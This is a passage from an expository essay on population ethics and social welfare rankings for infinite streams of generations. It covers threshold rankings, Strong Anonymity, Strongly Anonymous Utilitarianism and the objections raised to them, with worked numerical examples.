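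Nakano and Nishimura go too far in describing a chosen ending as "altruistic termination", which spares future people from suffering. Suppose wellbeing is log(consumption) + 2 and the critical level α is 2. A generation that consumes half a unit has wellbeing of about 1.3, so its members have lives worth living, yet the planner counts their existence as a loss. The planner would choose about 408 generations at wellbeing 1 if the critical level were zero, but chooses 55 generations at wellbeing 3 when α = 2. This difference comes from the same feature of positive critical levels that violates mere addition, so someone who rejects the feature for that violation has the same reason to reject the shorter dynasty.

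### Leaving more populations unranked

Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025), in *Population ethics with thresholds*, try to reduce the drawbacks of a critical level by giving up some comparisons between finite populations. One population is at least as good as another if its critical-level sum is higher by at least a threshold h(k), or in some versions by more than h(k), where k is the difference in population size. The threshold is zero for populations of equal size, so these are ranked by total wellbeing. To keep the ranking transitive, the threshold for a large difference in size must be no greater than the sum of the thresholds for smaller differences that add up to it.

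Let α = 2 and h(k) = 2k. The 801 people at 2.1 lead the ten people at 10 by only 0.1, and the threshold for a difference of 791 people is 1,582, so the two populations are unranked. A population with an extra person at 1 is also unranked against the same population without that person, because the gap is 1 and the threshold is 2. One person at −10 leads thirteen at 1 by 1, but the threshold is 24, so these are unranked too. The ranking does order some populations of different sizes. For example, 61 people at 5 lead ten at 10 by 103, which exceeds the threshold of 102.

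For positive α, Bossert and colleagues prove that a threshold ranking avoids the repugnant conclusion, avoids the sadistic conclusion and satisfies mere addition exactly when h(k) is at least αk for every k. This result depends partly on how the conditions are worded. Their mere addition principle requires only that the larger population not be worse, so an unranked pair satisfies it. An unranked pair violates Kamaga's version for endless futures, which requires the larger population to be at least as good. The first version is acceptable to someone who thinks that extra happy people never make things worse, but it can leave such cases without a definite verdict.

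The stated condition for avoiding the repugnant conclusion is too weak when the critical level α is at or below zero. It requires only that h(k) be greater than −αk for every k, which holds when α = 0 and the threshold is a constant 10. But 1,200 people at 0.1, with a total of 120, still rank above ten people at 10, with a total of 100, and enough people at any positive level rank above any given population in the same way. To rule this out, h(k)/k has to stay above −α by some fixed margin. The error does not affect the result for positive α.

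Unranked pairs are also a problem because adding people at the critical level, who contribute nothing to the sum, can prevent us from calling a large gain good or a large loss bad. With α = 2 and h(k) = 2k again, raising one person's wellbeing by 10 is an improvement. If we also add six people at 2, the sum is still 10 higher, but the threshold is now 12, so the two populations are unranked. The same happens if one person loses 10 and we add six people at 2.

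Thresholds proportional to k, like this one, give the same rankings as critical-band utilitarianism, an older proposal that replaces the single critical level with a range, here from 0 to 4. In *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, Thornley raises objections to both single-level and range views.

The 2016 theorems do not cover the threshold rankings, because Kamaga requires every pair of streams with a common tail to be ranked. Suppose two futures are identical except that one begins with ten people at 10 and the other with 801 at 2.1. A threshold ranking with α = 2 and h(k) = 2k would leave them unranked. Bossert and colleagues do not extend their rankings to endless futures, but we can apply the thresholds to the first T generations. Suppose one future has ten people at 5 in every generation and the other has twenty at 4, again with α =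 2. The larger population's lead grows by 10 per generation, while the threshold 2k grows by 20, so the pair is never ranked. A constant threshold of 100 would leave the pair unranked for only the first ten generations, because the lead exceeds 100 from the eleventh on.

### Deferring to parents

*Intergenerational Population Ethics*, a 2025 working paper by the economist Paolo Piacquadio, proposes taking the trade-off between the number of people and their wellbeing from people's own preferences. Under equality, the criterion defers to parents on how to balance the number of children against how well they live (Eden and Piacquadio 2025, *NE&EP Webinar on Monday, Sep. 8*). Piacquadio characterizes a family of such criteria and applies them to the Barro–Becker model, in which parents choose how many children to have.

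In Kamaga's framework, the evaluator sets the critical level α, which is the same for every generation. Deferring to parents makes the choice of α less arbitrary, but it gives no direct say to the children whose existence is in question. Piacquadio's family of criteria also generalizes discounted utilitarianism, so some of them give later generations less weight, which Finite Anonymity forbids.

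## Rankings that ignore the order in which people are counted

Kamaga's three rankings use dates to decide which parts of two futures to compare with each other. Suppose one policy leads to three people in the first generation and seven in the second, while another leads to four and then five. Counting by date, the fourth person belongs to the second generation under one policy and to the first under the other. These are probably different people, and there is no reason to pair them. In their 2022 working paper, Asheim and colleagues argue from such cases that when a choice affects who is born and how many, there is no natural way to pair the people in two futures or to order them for counting.

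They therefore impose Strong Anonymity on streams, which in this framework are endless lists of individual people whose wellbeing stays within some finite bounds. Under this condition, reordering the people in a stream never changes its value, even if infinitely many of them move. A weaker condition would require only that the ranking of two streams stay the same when both are reordered in the same way. Overtaking and catching-up already fail this weaker condition, but it still pairs the person in each position of one stream with the person in the same position of the other, and Strong Anonymity removes that pairing too.

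### Why identities might not matter

The authors accept that wide applicability is not enough to justify so strong an axiom. Their 2020 paper adds an argument from what we can observe. Asheim and colleagues picture future people as guests in Hilbert's Grand Hotel, the mathematician David Hilbert's imaginary hotel with infinitely many numbered rooms. We can observe the wellbeing in each room but not who occupies it. The argument has two premises:

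- Two futures with the same wellbeing in every room are equally good, whoever the guests are.
- Two futures are equally good if the same people live in both and each is equally well off in both, whichever rooms they occupy.

If the people in any future change positions in the list, each keeping their own wellbeing, then by the second premise the new future is as good as the old one. By the first premise, every other future with the same new list of wellbeing levels is also as good as the old one. Reordering a list therefore never changes its value.

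The first premise follows from the requirement that a stream be at least as good as itself. One list describes many futures that we cannot tell apart, so each has to be at least as good as every other. Philosophers who think time and place matter in ethics have reason to reject the second premise, which the authors call uncontroversial.

This argument covers only future people. *Evaluating Climate Policies by the Pareto Principle* (Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber 2022) applies the Pareto principle to existing people and the Suppes–Sen principle, which compares ranked lists, to future people. One state dominates another if it is better on one of these comparisons and at least as good on the other. To get Strong Anonymity for everyone, we must also assume that existing and future people count equally.

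### The conflict with Strong Pareto

The stream (1, 0, 1, 0, …) has infinitely many people at 1 and infinitely many at 0, so we can reorder its levels as (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …). The two streams are equally good by Strong Anonymity. But the second is better by Strong Pareto, since it has a 1 instead of a 0 in the second position and is otherwise the same. Therefore, no ranking can satisfy both axioms.

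Even the weak Pareto condition, which applies only when everyone gains, has to go. An example that the 2020 paper adapts from Fleurbaey and Michel begins with

(2/3, 1/3, 3/4, 1/4, 4/5, 1/5, …),

which we can reorder as

(3/4, 2/3, 4/5, 1/3, 5/6, 1/4, …).

Every position now has a higher level, yet the list contains exactly the same levels as before.

Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber (2022), in *Maximal sensitivity under Strong Anonymity*, work out how much of the Pareto principle a ranking can satisfy if it ignores order. Given four auxiliary axioms, a gain to one person counts as an improvement only if all but finitely many others are better off than that person by some fixed margin. The person must therefore start below the limit inferior, the lowest level that infinitely many people have or come arbitrarily close to.

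The 2020 paper proves that if a ranking ignores order, raising one person's wellbeing is not always an improvement. Suppose infinitely many people are at 1, infinitely many are at 9, and one person is at 4. Compare this stream with one in which that person is at 6 and everyone else is unchanged. We can reorder the original stream so that someone at 9 takes this person's position, and the person at 4 takes a position that someone at 1 held. The other people at 9 and at 1 shift along to fill the gaps. Every position now has at least as much wellbeing as in the stream with the person at 6. Since order doesn't matter, the original stream is at least as good as that one, so the rise from 4 to 6 is not an improvement.

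The same holds for someone above 9, but the proof also needs a weak equity axiom, which requires that transfers from richer to poorer people be acceptable at some rate. Suppose the rate is one for one. If someone at 10 rises to 18 while another person falls from 9 to 1, the change is not an improvement, because it reverses an acceptable transfer. Raising the other person back to 9 makes no difference, by the argument above, so the rise from 10 to 18 isn't an improvement either.

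Strong Anonymity makes most people's gains irrelevant, and the equity axiom ensures that the gains that still matter are those of the worst off. Without the equity axiom, a ranking could instead respond only to the gains of the best off.

### Building the criterion

Strongly Anonymous Utilitarianism, the criterion in the working paper, compares two streams in four steps.

1. Find the limit inferior of each stream. For (1, 0, 1, 0, …) it is 0, in whatever order we list the people.
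2. Drop everyone above it.
3. List the people below it from the worst-off up. If there are only finitely many, fill the remaining places with the limit inferior.
4. At each rank, subtract g(wellbeing) in the second list from g(wellbeing) in the first, and add up the differences. The first stream is at least as good if the sum is zero or more, possibly infinite, and does not depend on the order of adding.

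Let g be the identity, and compare (0, 3, 5, 5, …) with (1, 1, 5, 5, …). Both have a limit inferior of 5. Subtracting the second stream from the first gives −1, 2, 0, 0, …, which adds up to 1, so the first stream is better. The shortfalls below 5 show the same thing, since they total 5 + 2 = 7 in the first stream and 4 + 4 = 8 in the second. Adding ten thousand people at 100 to the second stream would not improve its ranking, because step 2 drops them.

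A stream with a higher limit inferior always ranks higher, so a lasting gain of 0.01 can outweigh any finite loss, as under Kamaga's earlier rankings. But a stream with everyone at 5.01 also ranks above one that alternates between 5 and 1,000,000, whereas overtaking and catching-up rank the alternating stream higher.

The last condition in step 4 leaves some streams unranked. In one of the paper's examples, the worst-off person is at z in the first stream and at 1/2 in the second. After that, the first stream is alternately ahead and behind over larger and larger groups of people, by totals of 1/3, 1/4, 1/5, 1/6 and so on. Adding these differences in rank order gives about z − 0.307. But the gains alone add up to infinity, and so do the losses, so adding in a different order could produce any total. The criterion therefore doesn't rank the two streams, whatever z is. A catching-up version,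 which always starts from the worst-off, ranks the first stream at least as high whenever z is at least about 0.307.

Other strongly anonymous rankings use the same lists but weight the ranks differently. Rank-discounted utilitarianism, which Zuber and Asheim extended to infinite streams, gives the worst-off person a weight of 1, the next β, the next β², and so on, with β between 0 and 1. In the example above, the weighted shortfalls are 5 + 2β and 4 + 4β, so the first stream is better if β is above 1/2 and worse if it is below. The comparison approaches the unweighted one as β approaches 1, and the ranking approaches a leximin rule defined by Asheim and Zuber (2011) as β approaches 0. That rule ranks (1, 1, 5, 5, …) higher because its worst-off person is better off.

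The rank-discounted and leximin rankings are both complete, and both can be defined explicitly. The results of Zame and Lauwers do not rule this out, because they depend on Pareto conditions that these rankings do not satisfy.

### The theorem

The main theorem concerns rankings that satisfy Strong Anonymity and four other basic conditions. They must compare any two streams with a common tail, never count a gain as making things worse, and satisfy two continuity axioms. For such a ranking, Strongly Anonymous Utilitarianism with some g is a subrelation if and only if four more axioms hold:

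- **Limited Inequity:** transfers from richer to poorer people are acceptable at some rate.
- **Liminf-Restricted Dominance:** raising someone from below the limit inferior is an improvement.
- **Liminf-Restricted Finite Separability:** if two streams differ only for finitely many people, all below the limit inferior, the comparison does not depend on the levels of the others.
- **Critical-Level Consistency:** adding one person at a given level is acceptable if and only if adding infinitely many people at that level is acceptable, and the same goes for additions that do not make things better.

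Like Kamaga's 2016 theorems, this one identifies the smallest member of a family of rankings. Limited Inequity also prevents g from being steeper at high levels than at low ones by more than some fixed factor. This excludes an exponential g, for example.

Critical-Level Consistency extends the insensitivity from one person's gain to the gains of infinitely many. If everyone starts at 0, raising one person to 1 makes no difference, because that person was already at the limit inferior. Adding a person at 1 to the original stream produces the same list, (1, 0, 0, 0, …), so this addition makes no difference either. By Critical-Level Consistency, adding infinitely many people at 1 also makes no difference. The resulting stream, (1, 0, 1, 0, …), is therefore only as good as (0, 0, 0, 0, …).

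The separability axiom is weaker than Existence Independence, on which Kamaga's earlier proofs rely. The criterion ranks (5, 5, 5, …) above (3, 5, 5, …). Adding infinitely many people at level 1 to both streams lowers the limit inferior to 1. Nobody is below that level, so the two streams become equally good. The loss from 5 to 3 no longer counts, only because infinitely many other people, whom the choice does not affect, are worse off. Under Kamaga's 2016 rankings, the loss would still count.

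### Adding people to an infinite population

If we add one person at 3 to (5, 5, 5, …), we get (3, 5, 5, …), the same list we would get if someone fell from 5 to 3, so the addition makes things worse. If the new person is at 7, the criterion drops them and nothing changes. Adding infinitely many people at 3 lowers the limit inferior to 3, which is worse still. Asheim and colleagues prove that, under their axioms, adding people to an infinite population never makes it better, however good their lives are.

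Adding a person now makes things worse if their wellbeing is below the limit inferior, rather than below a fixed α. Zero, the level of a neutral life, has no special role. For example, adding a person at 49 makes things worse if everyone else is at 50, but adding a person at 3 makes no difference if infinitely many people are at 1.

According to Asheim and colleagues, the repugnant conclusion cannot arise for the total number of people who ever live, because that number is always infinite and so cannot be traded off against wellbeing. They also place no value in itself on the number alive at one time, so they prefer slower population growth if it leaves people better off. The criterion also avoids Kamaga's version of the conclusion for endless futures, since it ranks ten people at 10 in every generation above any number at 0.1, without requiring a choice of α. By inference, the missing people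 in the earlier example of delayed expansion would make no difference, since everyone in it lives at 5.

All of this depends on the population being infinite. The 2020 paper supports that assumption with an estimate that future people could outnumber those now alive by about a million to one, if 1.1 billion people live on Earth at any time for another 500 million years. But the estimated population is finite. In a finite population, there is a last person, total numbers can differ, and the trade-off between numbers and wellbeing returns.

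### Gains that count for nothing

In *Strong anonymity and infinite streams*, Lauwers (2011) gives an example of a ranking that is hard to accept. In one stream, generations 10, 100, 1,000 and so on are at 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, …, and every other generation is at 1,000,000. In a second stream, generations 10, 100, 1,000 and so on are at 1,000,000, and the others are at 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, …. The two streams contain the same levels in different orders, so Strong Anonymity makes them equally good. If the third generation of the second stream then rises from 0.75 to 0.76, the second stream becomes better than the first.

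Lauwers uses the example against rank-discounted utilitarianism, but it also applies to Strongly Anonymous Utilitarianism, which reduces both original streams to 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, …. Lauwers accepts that order is irrelevant for a mere set of individuals, but for generations in time, how often something happens matters. An event that occurs every week differs from one that occurs every year, even if both occur infinitely often.

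The authors concede part of this when they discuss an older example with 100 people in each generation, in which either 99 are at 1 and one is at 0, or the reverse. They admit it is hard to argue that the two futures are equally good if the same people exist in both. They reply that the objection is weaker when population sizes differ, since people then have no natural counterparts. But the intuition that the first future is better does not seem to depend on counterparts. If we add a person at 0 to every generation of the second future, nobody can pair the two populations by position, and the first future still looks far better.

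The treatment of existing people raises a similar problem. Suppose a policy raises the well-being of everyone now alive from 7 to 8 and leaves all future people at 5. Under the dominance relation that Asheim and colleagues propose for climate policy, this is an improvement, because existing people gain and future people do not lose. Under Strongly Anonymous Utilitarianism, it makes no difference, because existing people are above the limit inferior in both cases. Someone who accepts Strong Anonymity only because future identities are unobservable can still count the policy as an improvement.

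### The reply from growth theory

Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber answer that the criterion still gives sensible guidance where economists would use it, and they show this in Ramsey's model of economic growth. The abstract of the published version, *Exploring infinite population utilitarianism under strong anonymity*, puts this application ahead of the axioms. In the model, each generation inherits a stock of capital, k, produces f(k), consumes some of it and leaves the rest. Wellbeing equals consumption. The Golden Rule stock allows the highest constant consumption, so it maximizes f(k) − k.

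Suppose f(k) = 2√k. The Golden Rule stock is 1, and it supports consumption of 1 forever. No feasible path has a limit inferior of consumption above 1, because consumption would then stay above 1 by a fixed margin from some date on, and capital would shrink by at least that margin in every generation until it ran out.

Suppose the first generation inherits 0.25, which produces 1 unit. If it consumes nothing, every later generation can consume 1, and the stream is (0, 1, 1, …). If g is the identity, this path is best because no other has a total shortfall below 1. A g that gives more weight to the worse-off favors spreading the sacrifice across generations. With g(c) = log(1 + c), the shortfall on this path is 0.69. It falls to 0.62 if the first generation consumes 0.2, the second about 0.79 and the rest 1.

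Asheim and colleagues prove that an optimal path exists for every initial stock. If the stock is at or below the Golden Rule level, consumption on an optimal path never falls, and the path is efficient (no generation can consume more without another consuming less), even though the criterion violates the Pareto principle.

With a larger initial stock, the guarantee fails. If the first generation inherits 2.25, it can produce 3, consume 2 and leave 1, which gives (2, 1, 1, …). Alternatively, every generation can consume 1 and leave the surplus capital unused. Both paths are optimal under the criterion, although the second wastes a unit that the first generation could have consumed.

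The reply also addresses only part of the original problem. The model has one level of wellbeing per period, so each generation has a natural counterpart on another path, and nobody is permanently poorer than their contemporaries. If every generation had some people at 1 and a majority at 10, the limit inferior would be at most 1, and raising the majority to 20 would not count as an improvement. Lauwers agrees that strongly anonymous rankings cause no trouble for streams that never fall, so the dispute is about streams that fall at some point.

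### Giving time and place a role

Some philosophers and economists let the location of wellbeing matter. According to Wilkinson (2020), in *Infinite aggregation*, we can hold that a world is better if every region of space and time contains more value, or that it is better if every person has more, but not both. Wilkinson argues that the second option leads to serious problems, including incomparability.

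The reordered stream that began with 2/3 and 1/3 shows how the two ideas conflict. Suppose both versions contain the same people with the same wellbeing, but living at different dates. Every date has a higher level in the second version, so a view based on regions ranks it higher. On a view based on people, neither version is better, because nobody is better or worse off. The second premise of the hotel argument agrees with the view based on people. Anyone who denies that premise has to accept that moving people around in time can improve the world without benefiting anyone.

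Strongly Anonymous Utilitarianism does not satisfy Wilkinson's second option either. If everyone starts at 0 and their welfare rises to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, every person gains, but the limit inferior is still 0 and the criterion ranks the two streams as equally good. The criterion avoids some incomparability by treating more pairs as ties. It ranks (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …) as equally good, while a ranking that only has to stay the same when both streams are reordered in the same way may leave them unranked.

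Marcus Pivato, in *Population ethics in an infinite universe*, agrees that an infinite population leaves no trade-off between numbers and quality of life, and asks how to evaluate people spread across time and space. Pivato favours the limit of average wellbeing over larger and larger regions of space and time, because of properties that no rival view shares. With one person per period, (1, 0, 1, 0, …) averages 1/2, so it is better than (0, 0, 0, …). Lauwers's two streams average 1,000,000 and 1.

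But a change that affects only finitely many people doesn't alter an average. Both (0, 5, 5, …) and (5, 5, 5, …) have an average of 5, while Strongly Anonymous Utilitarianism ranks the second higher. Lauwers suggests comparing streams first by how often each level occurs in the long run, and then perhaps using a Pareto criterion to break ties. This would also rank (5, 5, 5, …) higher, but it would rank (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …) above (1, 0, 1, 0, …) even if the same people lived in both and each person was as well off in one as in the other.
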